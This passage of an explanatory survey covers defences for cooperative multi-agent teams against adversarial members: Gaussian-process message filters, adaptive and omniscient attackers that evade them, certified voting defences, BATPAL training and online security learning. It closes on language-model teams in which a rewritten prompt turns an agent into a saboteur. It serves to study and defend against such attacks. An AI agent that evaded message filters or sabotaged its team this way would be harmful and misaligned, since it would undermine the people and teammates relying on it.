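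The filter is effective against better-informed adversaries because it compares neighbours. A simpler filter checked only whether each message was plausible on its own, and an adversary that knew this filter raised the loss by 61%, compared with 29% under the full filter. However, the simpler filter did better against the adversary trained to evade the full one, removing 39% of the harm instead of 15%. Knowing one filter exactly is therefore only partly useful against another.

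The filter must also assume a maximum number of adversaries. In a team of eight with one to three cautious adversaries, the honest agents were right 71–77% of the time when the filter allowed for at least as many adversaries as there were. When it allowed for too few, accuracy fell to 52–58%. Allowing for too many reduced accuracy only slightly.

### Six agents cover a grid

The second experiment used the coverage task and a self-interested adversary. Mitchell and colleagues compared the area covered by step 58, when six perfectly efficient agents would have finished, with the area that a fully cooperative team covers by then.

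With a naive adversary and no filter, the team covered 64% of the area it normally covers, about as much as agents that move at random and do not communicate. With the filter on, it covered 92%. Mitchell and colleagues attribute the remaining shortfall to the adversary's own movements, which do little for the common goal. With an omniscient adversary and the filter on, the team covered 80%.

The adversary's own coverage shows more clearly how much its knowledge helps it. With the filter off, the naive agent had covered 4.3 times as much as an average teammate by step 345, but only 0.82 times as much with it on. The filter reduced the omniscient agent's ratio only from 2.7 to 2.4.

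The training set-up probably makes the filter look more effective than it is. During the adversary's training, the program applied the weights only to the adversary's messages and treated all agents as able to hear one another. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this made it harder for the adversary to learn to manipulate the others.

They also tried replacing the sum of the messages with their median, which limits the influence of any one sender. This reduced even a fully cooperative team to 71% of normal coverage, only slightly better than no communication. In this task, a message that differs from the others is often the useful one, because it describes ground that no other agent has seen.

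### Why no harmless filter can catch every adversary

Mitchell and colleagues argue that a filter with almost no effect on honest teams cannot reliably catch every adversary, because a capable adversary can make its messages as similar to honest ones as it needs to.

Suppose a filter rejects honest messages with probability α. Let δ be the largest difference, over all possible sets of messages, between the probability that an honest agent's message falls in the set and the probability that an adversary's does. The rejected messages form one such set, so the filter rejects an adversary's message with probability at most α + δ. If α = 1% and δ = 4%, an adversary's message gets through with probability at least 95%.

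Messages can be dangerous even if δ is zero. Suppose only one robot can see whether an aisle is blocked, and the aisle is blocked half the time. A robot that always reports the opposite of what it sees will report "blocked" half the time, just as an honest one would. Every report is false, but no filter that checks only the message can detect this. The team needs another source of information, such as a second robot with a view of the aisle or a record of which reports later proved true. Mitchell and colleagues suggest using a sender's past messages and whether its actions fit what it claims to see, neither of which their filter checks. Either would leave an omniscient agent fewer lies to choose from.

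Since some lies will always get through, it is better to judge a filter by comparing the most harm any attack can do with the filter and without it than by its detection rate. By this standard, the filter is more useful than the figure of 15% suggests. That figure compares the same omniscient agent with the filter on and off, but without a filter the team would face a worse attack. In the image experiment, the worst attack raised the loss by 578% without the filter and by 29% with it. In the coverage experiment, the filter reduced the team's shortfall from 36% to 20%.

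These are the worst attacks the researchers found, but worse ones may be possible. In the image experiment, the adversary knew how the filter would compare messages, but it computed each message from its own observation alone, without knowing what its neighbours were seeing at that moment. An adversary that also knew the state of the world could tailor each false message to what its neighbours saw, and might do more damage than the "omniscient" agent did.

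### Testing against an attacker that knows the defence

Researchers working on image classifiers faced this problem earlier. An adversarial example is an input, such as a slightly altered picture, designed to make a network go wrong. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten methods for detecting such inputs against three kinds of attacker. A zero-knowledge attacker is unaware of the detector, like the naive agent. A perfect-knowledge attacker knows the detector and all its parameters, like the omniscient agent. A limited-knowledge attacker doesn't know the parameters, but it knows what kind of detector it faces and how its designers trained it, which is considerably more than a cautious agent knows.

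One detector caught 98.5% of zero-knowledge attacks on pictures of handwritten digits. When the attacker took the detector into account, every attack succeeded, with changes to the pictures only about 10% larger. Carlini and Wagner defeated all ten detection methods this way. They also did so without knowing the parameters, by training their own copy of the defence and attacking the copy, since an input that fools one network often fools another.

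Using knowledge of the defence seems to have weakened these attackers much less than it weakened the omniscient agent. One likely reason is that the detectors could examine only the picture, while the message filter can compare a report with what other agents see. Another possible reason is that Carlini and Wagner searched harder for attacks.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one constructed after the defence is fully specified, using knowledge of that defence. If the defence then changes, it must be tested with a new adaptive attack. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) regard testing against an attacker unaware of the defence as a bare minimum, and passing such a test does not suggest that the defence will withstand other attacks. On this view, the filter's 99.7% against the naive agent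 is weak evidence of security. The result still has some practical value, because a team may meet an adversary that learned its messages before the filter was installed.

An adversary can also adapt without reading the defence. Xue, Qiu and colleagues (2021), in *Mis-spoke or mis-lead*, trained a filter with two parts: a detector that picks out suspicious messages, and a second network that tries to reconstruct what the sender should have said. They tested it in two versions of a game in which agents hunt prey together:

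1. An attacker learned, by trial and error, to send messages that cut the team's return by 40% in one version and 33% in the other.
2. The researchers fixed the attacker's policy and trained the filter against it, which brought the return back close to normal.
3. They then fixed the filter and let the attacker learn again. The return fell by about 30% and 20%.

The attacker never had access to the team's networks. It needed only practice and feedback on the team's reward, so keeping the filter secret would not have stopped it.

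Xue and colleagues therefore train a growing set of filters against a growing set of attackers. In each round they compute the best random mixture for each side, train a new attacker against the mixture of filters and a new filter against the mixture of attackers, and add both to the sets. In the hunting game and two StarCraft battles, this raised the defended team's return by 2% to 11% compared with a single filter. The gains are modest, but they show that training can prepare a filter for attackers that adapt.

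Even a test with adaptive attacks can miss the strongest attack. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defences whose designers had already tried adaptive attacks. They conclude that nobody can automate such attacks, because each defence needs an attack carefully fitted to it. Mitchell and colleagues and Xue and colleagues used a standard algorithm to train an adversary against a filter, so their tests may underestimate what an expert could achieve.

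A faulty sensor does not need this kind of test, because its errors do not adapt to the filter. Rare failures also matter less when the only threat is a faulty sensor. In an example from Carlini and colleagues, a system fails on one input in a billion, and a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing it. A faulty sensor will almost never produce that input, but an adversary that finds it can produce it at will.

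Still, false messages can pass the Gaussian-process filter even if the agents sending them know nothing about it. If fog gives every drone in an area the same false view, their messages will agree and the filter is unlikely to reject them.

### Is omniscience a realistic assumption?

Xue and colleagues call an attacker with complete knowledge of the networks and their defences "too idealistic" for many real situations. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems*, also say that attackers are usually not omniscient. Most attackers probably do start with incomplete knowledge, but an intruder that takes over one robot in a uniform fleet obtains the filter along with the rest of the robot's software. Xue and colleagues' experiment shows how an attacker without such access can make up for the missing knowledge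 through practice.

Security engineers have long preferred not to rely on an attacker's ignorance. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs advised that a military cipher should remain safe even if the enemy captured the system. Carlini and colleagues apply this principle to machine learning, but allow small secrets that the defender can easily replace and that an attacker cannot work out by querying the system. A fresh random choice at every step meets both conditions. A filter's fixed settings are a poor secret because an adversarial agent can infer them by sending slightly different messages and watching which ones its teammates act on.

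Secrecy can even make a system less safe. Park and Park (2026), in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, model hackers who choose which system to search for flaws. Good hackers report flaws so that someone can fix them, while bad hackers exploit them and usually gain more. Suppose it costs nothing to examine an open system and 3 units to examine a closed one, and that finding a flaw is worth 2 to a good hacker and 10 to a bad one. Only bad hackers will examine the closed system, so they will find its flaws first. Park and Park prove that closed systems are more likely than open ones to suffer a successful attack in equilibrium, provided that there are enough potential hackers and at least some good hackers can examine open systems at no cost.

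This argument applies better to a widely used message filter than to one in a private warehouse. If no outside researcher would examine the private filter, publishing it might help only attackers. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) distinguishes secrecy as one protection among many from secrecy as the main protection. An operator can reasonably keep its filter's settings private, as long as the team would still perform acceptably if the settings leaked.

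Even if omniscient adversaries are rare, assuming one is useful because it gives an upper bound on the harm that less informed adversaries with the same goal and powers can do. An informed agent can always send what an uninformed one would have sent. *Finding the Weakest Link* (Standen, Kim and Szabo, 2026) gives its attacker full knowledge of the team's networks for this reason. The attacker is outside the team and alters some of the messages reaching one agent at a time. It computes how sensitive each agent's decision is to each incoming message, and uses this to choose which agent to attack, which messages to alter and when.

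The attack was tested on navigation, hunting and traffic tasks, against teams that shared their observations directly and teams that had learned a vocabulary of four messages. In the larger traffic task, it raised collisions among observation-sharing agents from well under one per episode to more than ten. The teams with a learned vocabulary were much harder to disrupt, though the tests covered only one method of learning a vocabulary.

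The attack was the most effective in half of the thirty scenarios, where Standen and colleagues report an average improvement of 42% over the alternatives. In the rest, other attacks that also used the victims' networks did as well or better, and some attacks improved the team's performance. Full knowledge therefore does not guarantee the strongest attack, because the attacker still has to find that attack. The teams had no filter, so these results measure the value of knowing the policies, not of knowing a defence.

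### Guarantees that do not depend on what the attacker knows

Since tests can miss the worst attack, some researchers look for defences with a proof, called certified defences. Sun and colleagues developed one for messages, the ablated message ensemble or AME. It protects an agent in a team of N if an attacker alters at most C of the N − 1 messages it receives, where C is less than half of them:

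1. During training, which involves no attacks, the agent learns to act on k messages chosen at random from those it receives.
2. After deployment, it works out which action it would take for every possible set of k messages.
3. If it chooses from a list of actions, it takes the one with the most votes. If its actions are continuous, such as an acceleration, it takes the median in each dimension.

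With nine agents and k = 2, the agent receives eight messages, which form 28 pairs. If two messages are false, 13 pairs contain at least one of them and 15 contain neither. Those 15 pairs are a majority, so for continuous actions the median in each dimension lies within the range of actions based on them, whatever the attacker knows or sends. In general, this guarantee requires more than half of the sets of k messages to contain no false message. Setting k = 1 always meets this condition, but the agent then acts on only one message at a time and loses much of the benefit of communication.

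An action within the honest range can be unsafe. Suppose eight honest pairs suggest swerving left around an obstacle and seven suggest swerving right. If the attacker can make the other 13 pairs suggest going straight, the median action is to go straight into the obstacle. Sun and colleagues still consider actions within the range relatively safe in many practical problems, especially when the honest suggestions are close together.

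When the agent chooses from a list of actions, the guarantee holds only if the winning action has more votes than the false messages could affect, which here means at least 14 of 28. In the same example, "straight" would win with only 13 votes, so the guarantee would not apply. The agent would know this, because it can check the count at every step. When the guarantee holds at every step, the agent's return is at least the lowest that the trained policy could get from random sets of honest messages.

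Sun and colleagues tested AME with k = 2 in a food-collecting task with nine agents and a stock-management task with ten. Their strongest attacker learned by trial and error which messages would lower one victim's reward most. With one or two false messages, the victim did about as well as without an attack. With three, where the guarantee no longer applied, AME still did better than ordinary training or training against a learned attacker. Agents without AME sometimes did worse than agents that ignored all messages.

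AME relies on honest messages overlapping enough that the agent can do without some of them. Song, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards High Semantic Fidelity*, added AME to an existing communication method and tested it on Hallway, a task in which every message is essential. Even without an attack, the combination succeeded only about 5% of the time in one version and 4% in another, while a different robust method succeeded at least 98% of the time. In two StarCraft battles, the combination won 49% and 78% of games without an attack, but only 15% and 6% under the strongest single-step attack. That attack seems to have altered all the messages, so it falls outside AME's guarantee. The Hallway result is more informative because it shows that the method behind the guarantee can lower performance even when nobody is attacking. If only one agent knows something the team needs, ignoring its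 message can do as much harm as believing a false one.

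## Defending a team that does not know which type it faces

A defence that suits one type of adversary can fail against another. ROMANCE, for example, trains a team against an attacker that can force only a few bad actions per episode. Kazari and Dán tested a ROMANCE team on the StarCraft map 2s3z, where each side has five units. It won 97% of its games when all five units cooperated, but only 5% when one unit worked against the team throughout. Kazari and Dán call the comparison unfair because ROMANCE was not designed for such an attacker, but a deployed team cannot choose which type of adversary it faces.

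Preparing for an adversary can also make a team perform worse when none appears. The belief-based method of Li and colleagues prepares a team for one worst-case traitor, and in their tests the team cooperated as well as an ordinary one when nobody attacked. But in Kazari and Dán's foraging task, a team trained with this method scored 0.59 without an attack, compared with 0.97 for an ordinary team, on a scale from 0 for the worst results to 1 for the best. The method is also hard to train. Li and colleagues found that the simulated adversary's learning could become unstable even in a toy game and that its learning rate needed extensive tuning, so they updated the adversary more often than the team instead of in larger steps.

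The table pairs each type with a defence.

| Type | Matching defence | What it assumes | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty sensor | Average or compare overlapping readings | Errors are mostly independent | Fog or a shared bug misleads every sensor at once |
| Faulty agent | Inject faults in training (MARTA) | Faults change actions, one agent at a time | The fault is in observations or messages |
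| Self-interested | Shared rewards or fines | The agent learns under the new rewards | Its policy no longer changes, or its owner ignores the transfers |
| Disruptive | Remove the opportunity for the hindrance | Designers know which hindrance it seeks | It seeks a different one |
| Malicious | Maximin training, with beliefs about teammates | A limit on bad agents or attacks | The team becomes too cautious, or meets an unfamiliar attack |
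| Byzantine | Trimmed mean | At most H bad agents, and enough links | The harm comes through actions |
| Naive or cautious, any goal | Gaussian-process message filter | Nearby agents see related things | The sender knows the filter |
| Omniscient, any goal | Vote over small sets of messages (AME) | Honest messages overlap, and few are false | Only one agent has the information the team needs |

Designers can combine some of these defences, such as a message filter and fault injection, which protect different channels. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that their filter could complement methods that check a sender's radio signal, because the two rely on different evidence. Other combinations conflict. A fine that restrains a self-interested agent encourages a purely malicious one, and a team that has learned to avoid its teammates may lose the help it needs when a sensor breaks.

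Another approach is to train one team against many adversaries and let it work out during the episode how to respond to the one it faces.

### A continuum of types

Kazari and Dán presented a method of this kind, BATPAL (Bayesian type-partitioned adversarial learning), at ICLR in 2026. In their model, each agent has a hidden type θ between 0 and 1, representing its reward function. An agent of type 0 maximises the team's reward, an agent of type 1 minimises it, and agents of other types have other reward functions. Types stay fixed during an episode, and the main version assumes at most one adversary.

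The intermediate numbers are labels. The model requires only that each reward function has its own number, so an agent of type 0.5 need not be half as hostile as one of type 1. By contrast, agents with similar weights a and b on their own return and the others' return have similar goals.

The team's aim is a low Bayesian regret. Let V(π, ρ) be the team's expected return when the honest agents follow policy π and the adversary follows policy ρ. Regret against ρ is the return the honest agents could have earned by responding as well as possible, minus what they did earn:

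max over π′ of V(π′, ρ) − V(π, ρ).

Bayesian regret is the average of this quantity over the adversaries the team might meet, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose 80% of adversaries are mild and 20% are severe. A defence that falls 1 point short against mild adversaries and 20 short against severe ones has a Bayesian regret of 4.8. A defence that falls 4 points short against both has a Bayesian regret of 4, so it is the better choice, even though it does worse against the more common adversary.

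An adversary could have any of infinitely many reward functions, so no team can train against them all. Teammates also cannot observe an agent's reward function, only the agent's actions and their effects. Kazari and Dán therefore group adversaries by the damage they cause.

### Severity

To measure damage, they first train an ordinary cooperative team, the reference team π₀. Vmax is its expected return when every member is loyal, and Vmin is the lowest expected return that an adversary in control of one particular member can impose on it. The severity of an adversary's policy ρ is the share of this possible damage that it causes:

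η(ρ) = (Vmax − V(π₀, ρ)) / (Vmax − Vmin).

On 2s3z, Vmax is set to 15.3 and Vmin to 4. An adversary that reduces the reference team's return to 10 has a severity of 5.3/11.3, or about 0.47.

They then divide the scale into K equal bands, where band k covers severities above (k − 1)/K and up to k/K. With K = 4, the adversary in the example belongs to band 2. No band is empty, at least when agents observe the full state, because an adversary can mix its most harmful policy with normal behaviour, and its severity moves continuously from 0 to 1 as it changes the mixture.

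Severity is the share of the possible damage that a message causes, whatever the sender's motive. In the invented coverage example, the team covers 60 cells after an honest report and 22 after the most harmful message, so the possible damage is 38 cells. The team loses 6 cells when a self-interested agent makes a large false claim, a severity of 0.16. It loses 3 cells when a malicious agent exaggerates only slightly because it suspects a filter, a severity of 0.08. With four bands, both messages fall in band 1. A false alarm has a severity of 0.42 and falls in band 2, whether a disruptive agent raises it on purpose or a broken encoder sends it by accident.

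To decide how to act for the rest of the episode, the team may not need to know why its teammate misbehaves. Afterwards, however, an engineer who knows only the band cannot tell whether to change the agent's rewards, repair it or remove it.

The bands guarantee some variety. Kazari and Dán prove that two adversaries with different severities must behave differently, and that the minimum difference in behaviour grows with the square of the difference in the returns they impose. But two adversaries with the same severity can behave very differently too, and at any point in training the team meets only one policy from each band.

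### Training against the worst policy in each band

After training the reference team, BATPAL repeats these steps:

1. It picks a case at random: either no adversary, or an adversary from band k in control of agent v. With five agents and four bands there are 21 cases.
2. It updates that band's adversary to lower the current team's return, while keeping its damage to the reference team within the band.
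3. It updates the belief network, which, as in Li and colleagues' method, estimates the probability of each case from an honest agent's history.
4. It updates the honest agents' policy, which takes the belief as an input along with the agent's history, to raise the team's return.

The second step needs two sets of games, because the adversary's objective concerns the current team and its limit concerns the reference team. If l and h are the reference team's returns at the edges of the band, the adversary minimises

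V(π, ρ) − λ log(V(π₀, ρ) − l) − λ log(h − V(π₀, ρ)).

The logarithmic terms grow without limit as the adversary approaches either edge, which keeps it inside the band. The constant λ sets the strength of these terms. Because the reference team never changes, the bands stay the same while the trained team improves.

In the four main environments, training took 2.4 to 4.2 times as long as ordinary cooperative training, and 12% to 28% longer than the fastest rival defence.

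### What the regret bound promises

Suppose the honest agents know which member is compromised and which band its policy belongs to, and they use the policy with the best worst-case return against that band. Kazari and Dán prove that their regret against any adversary in the band is at most

k(Vmax − Vmin)/K.

No response to the adversary can earn more than Vmax. By the definition of severity, the reference team earns at least Vmax − k(Vmax − Vmin)/K against every adversary in band k. The policy with the best worst case earns at least as much, so it falls short of Vmax, and therefore of the best response, by no more than the bound.

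With K = 4, the values for 2s3z are:

| Band | Severity | Reference team's return | Bound on regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Above 0, up to 0.25 | 12.48 to 15.3 | 2.83 |
| 2 | Above 0.25, up to 0.5 | 9.65 to 12.48 | 5.65 |
| 3 | Above 0.5, up to 0.75 | 6.83 to 9.65 | 8.48 |
| 4 | Above 0.75, up to 1 | 4 to 6.83 | 11.3 |

With a single band, which amounts to ordinary maximin training, the bound is 11.3 for every adversary, however mild.

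The bound is weaker than it looks, because the reference team also satisfies it. That team has no defence, yet by definition it loses no more than k(Vmax − Vmin)/K to an adversary in band k. The bound therefore shows only that a policy matched to a mild band cannot be disastrously cautious. Evidence that training against the bands helps has to come from BATPAL's experiments. The bound also assumes that agents observe the full state and know the band, which they do not in StarCraft.

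### Ten attacks in four environments

Kazari and Dán used two StarCraft maps, 2s3z with five units and MMM with ten, as well as Level-Based Foraging with five agents and Spread, in which three agents have to cover a set of landmarks. They compared BATPAL, with K = 4, with ordinary training by MAPPO and with three other defences:

- EIR-MAPPO is the belief-based method of Li and colleagues.
- Gen-Maxmin prepares for an adversary that does its worst at half of the steps, chosen at random, and cooperates at the rest.
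- RAP prepares for a population of adversaries that all try to minimise the team's reward.

Four of the ten attackers came from BATPAL's own training, one from each band, and three came from the training of the rival defences. No team had met the remaining three, ACT, DYN-1 and DYN-2. ACT minimises the team's reward. DYN-1 and DYN-2 do the same while trying to look normal, DYN-2 more so. Each attacker controlled each possible agent for 50 episodes. The table gives win rates on 2s3z, and its last column is for a team that trained against the attacker in question and was told its type.

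| Attacker | BATPAL | EIR-MAPPO | Gen-Maxmin | RAP | Undefended | Known type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Band 1 | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Band 2 | 0.55 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.94 |
| Band 3 | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| Band 4 | 0.70 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| From EIR-MAPPO | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.65 |
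| From Gen-Maxmin | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.08 | 0.69 |
| From RAP | 0.51 | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.58 | 0.00 | 0.64 |
| ACT | 0.72 | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| DYN-1 | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.83 |
| DYN-2 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.90 |

A team that guesses wrong about its attacker can lose almost every game. The team in the Gen-Maxmin column won 64% of its games against the attacker it had trained with, but only 1% against the attacker from RAP's training. BATPAL's lowest win rate was 38%.

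BATPAL had the best result in 29 of 40 comparisons across all four environments. It came first in eleven of the twelve comparisons with ACT, DYN-1 and DYN-2, which are the fairest of the 40. When there was no attack, it did about as well as the undefended team or slightly better.

BATPAL did better against band 4 adversaries than against band 2 adversaries, although band 4 adversaries do more damage to the reference team. A likely reason is that severe attackers are easier to recognise. Kazari and Dán cite their earlier finding that the more damage an attack does, the more abnormal the compromised agent looks to its teammates.

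### Where BATPAL loses

On the StarCraft map 2s3z, Gen-Maxmin and RAP both beat BATPAL at the mildest severity, band 1, with win rates of 84% and 79% against 66%. A band 1 adversary behaves normally much of the time, which is close to what Gen-Maxmin prepares for. This could explain Gen-Maxmin's result but not RAP's, because RAP trains only against attackers that do as much harm as they can. On another StarCraft map, 11m, all three rivals did better than BATPAL against band 1, and EIR-MAPPO won 51% of its games against the attacker from its own training, while BATPAL won 29%.

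In the four main environments, BATPAL outperformed the other defences even against the attackers those defences trained with in seven of twelve cases, although Kazari and Dán write that it almost always does so. They also describe its performance against unseen attackers as almost free of regret. This fits its result against ACT on 2s3z, where it came within 0.03 of the team that knew the type, but against DYN-1 the gap was 0.31.

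Every defence also appears to have faced the same attackers. If so, the tests do not measure how well BATPAL would cope with a new attacker trained against the finished team, which is the most important test of a defence against an omniscient adversary.

On the 2s3z map, removing the belief lowered BATPAL's win rate against ACT from 0.72 to 0.33. Using three bands instead of four lowered it to 0.16, while using five raised it to 0.79. On the larger map, MMM, the number of bands, K, made almost no difference, so designers cannot assume that one value will suit every task.

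Giving the team the true band instead of its own estimate did not help much either, as that version won only 34% of its games against ACT. Kazari and Dán explain that the band describes how severe an attack is, not how the attacker behaves. A team that is always given the correct band in training may learn one fixed response to each band, which may not suit an unfamiliar attacker in the same band. Agents that are uncertain about the band can probably mix several responses. In Spread, the true band did help against DYN-1, raising the score from 0.67 to 0.78.

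The method can treat several compromised agents as one compound adversary, although the number of possible groups grows quickly. Kazari and Dán trained a ten-unit team on MMM to handle three compromised members. With two compromised, it won 32% of its games against ACT, compared with 24% for RAP and 6% for Gen-Maxmin. No team won any games with three compromised.

### Learning while a hidden adversary acts

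BATPAL's agents update their beliefs after deployment, but their networks no longer change. A team could instead keep learning while the adversary is present. *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks*, a theoretical paper from August 2026, examines what such a team could achieve without knowing who is compromised or why.

In its model, a central planner announces an action for every agent. An unknown but fixed group of agents sees the plan and may replace its own part of it. The planner sees the state and the reward, but never learns which actions the agents really took. It wants policies with a high security value, W(π), which is the return that policy π guarantees against the worst replacements the group could make. Let v* be the highest security value any policy can reach, and let m be the return the current policy actually earns. The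 shortfall in security then splits into two parts:

v* − W(π) = (v* − m) + (m − W(π)).

The return regret, v* − m, is the part the planner can reduce by learning from its rewards. The response gap, m − W(π), is the difference between what the policy earned and what it would have earned if the adversary had done its worst. Suppose v* is 6, and a policy earns 8, which looks excellent, but only because the adversary is holding back. If the adversary did its worst, the policy would earn 2. The return regret is −2 and the response gap is 6, which add up to 4, so the policy is 4 points less secure than it could be.

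No algorithm can remove the response gap by learning from such data. Suppose a robot can deliver a parcel through either of two aisles, and a compromised teammate can block one of them but never does. Every delivery succeeds, so the planner cannot learn which aisle is safe. Whatever rule the planner uses, in some warehouse layout it sends the robot down the vulnerable aisle at least half the time on average. The paper proves this for a problem with two agents and one step, even if the planner is told which agent is compromised.

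An adversary that always does as much harm as it can leaves no response gap, so the most hostile behaviour is also the most informative. A patient adversary gives the team no information about the danger until it attacks, and it would also defeat a belief network.

For the part that the planner can learn, the paper gives an algorithm whose total expected return regret over T episodes grows roughly as

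H²S√(AT),

where H is the number of steps in an episode, S the number of states and A the number of joint actions. The average regret per episode therefore halves when the number of episodes quadruples. The algorithm never identifies the compromised agents.

The guarantee is far from practical use. With ten states, ten steps and two agents that each have two actions, the stated bound exceeds the largest possible regret until about 80 billion episodes have passed. The algorithm may do much better than its bound, but in each episode it must also solve an optimisation problem that nobody has shown how to solve efficiently.

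The paper also shows that the team should plan differently depending on whether the compromised agents see the plan before they act. If they do, the planner gains nothing by choosing at random, but if they don't, random choices may be essential. For example, a robot that tosses a coin to choose between two aisles is safer only if the saboteur has to pick an aisle before seeing the result.

### Does robustness to one disturbance carry over to others?

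A team that does not know its adversary's type may also not know whether the adversary will interfere with actions, observations or messages. BATPAL's adversaries take over an agent's actions, so its results do not show whether the team could withstand false observations or messages. The broadest evidence on this question comes from the 2025 study by Li and colleagues, in which robustness to disturbed actions did not reliably carry over to disturbed observations.

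The researchers used 13 disturbances, of which six affected observations, six affected actions and one changed the environment, for example the mass of an object. The disturbances of observations and actions were random, greedy (the most harmful at each step) or learned, and affected either every agent slightly or one agent more strongly. For each of 18 tasks, the researchers trained 34 versions of a team with five random seeds each, changing one training setting at a time. They tested every team without disturbance and both during and after each disturbance, which gives 27 conditions.

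Robustness is the return a team earns while a disturbance lasts, and resilience is the return it earns afterward, starting from the state the disturbance left it in. A power grid is robust if it keeps running through voltage fluctuations, and resilient if it restores supply after an earthquake. In tests, robustness and resilience were correlated under mild disturbances but showed little correlation under severe ones. A team needs resilience if one of its robots jams and later recovers, but depends more on robustness if it has a permanent saboteur.

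Li and colleagues found that correlations between disturbances of observations, actions and the environment were significantly lower than correlations within each kind. This result doesn't establish their stronger claim that the three kinds are uncorrelated. They found a similar but statistically weaker difference between disturbing one agent and disturbing all of them.

Two defences reportedly fail outside the conditions they were designed for. M3DDPG prepares a team for small disturbances of every agent but fails under a large disturbance of one. EIR-MAPPO prepares a team for hostile actions but remains vulnerable to false observations. The paper that introduced EIR-MAPPO reported that it coped well with altered observations, but only in comparison with other defences. A team can do better than teams using other defences and still lose a lot of performance.

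The study is a limited guide to adversarial members. Even in its strongest disturbance of one agent's actions, the harmful policy had a weight of only 0.2 and the agent's normal policy had 0.8. In Kazari and Dán's tests, by contrast, the agents were fully compromised.

Better training settings helped against many disturbances at once. In nine of the 18 tasks, the settings mattered more than the choice of learning algorithm. It generally helped to let the critic learn faster than the policy, to use the Leaky ReLU activation function, and to keep the best network found during training instead of the last. GAE and PopArt, two standard techniques for estimating and rescaling returns, tended to do harm. The best settings for each task raised resilience by 60% on average and cooperation by 53%. They also raised the robustness of ERNIE, an existing robust training method, by 66%. These gains are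 probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers chose the settings by the same measures they then reported. Tuning is still a sensible first step for a team that does not know which type of adversary it faces, since it requires no guess about the adversary's goal.

### Teams of language models

In a team of language models, an agent's type usually comes from its instructions rather than a reward, so an attacker can create an adversary by rewriting a prompt. Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *TAMAS*, did this in teams of four agents with separate roles and tools, using ten models that are now old. A single agent told to give nonsensical or harmful output, which they call Byzantine, succeeded in 20% to 70% of cases, depending on the model and how the team was organised. Colluding agents succeeded in 0% to 34%, partly because an attack failed if only one accomplice completed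 its task. Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, found much less harm when a team had to agree on an answer. Their agents ranked survival items after an imagined accident. When one member had the worst possible ranking and instructions to sabotage the result, the team's ranking became only slightly worse. Pappu and colleagues suggest that the agents' habit of compromising diluted the saboteur's view, as it also diluted the views of experts. On standard test questions, the teams scored 6% to 41% below what they could have achieved by always following a member with the right answer. The difference between the two studies probably owes more to the saboteurs' powers than to their instructions, since a saboteur in a discussion has to persuade the others, while one with its own tools can act without their agreement.
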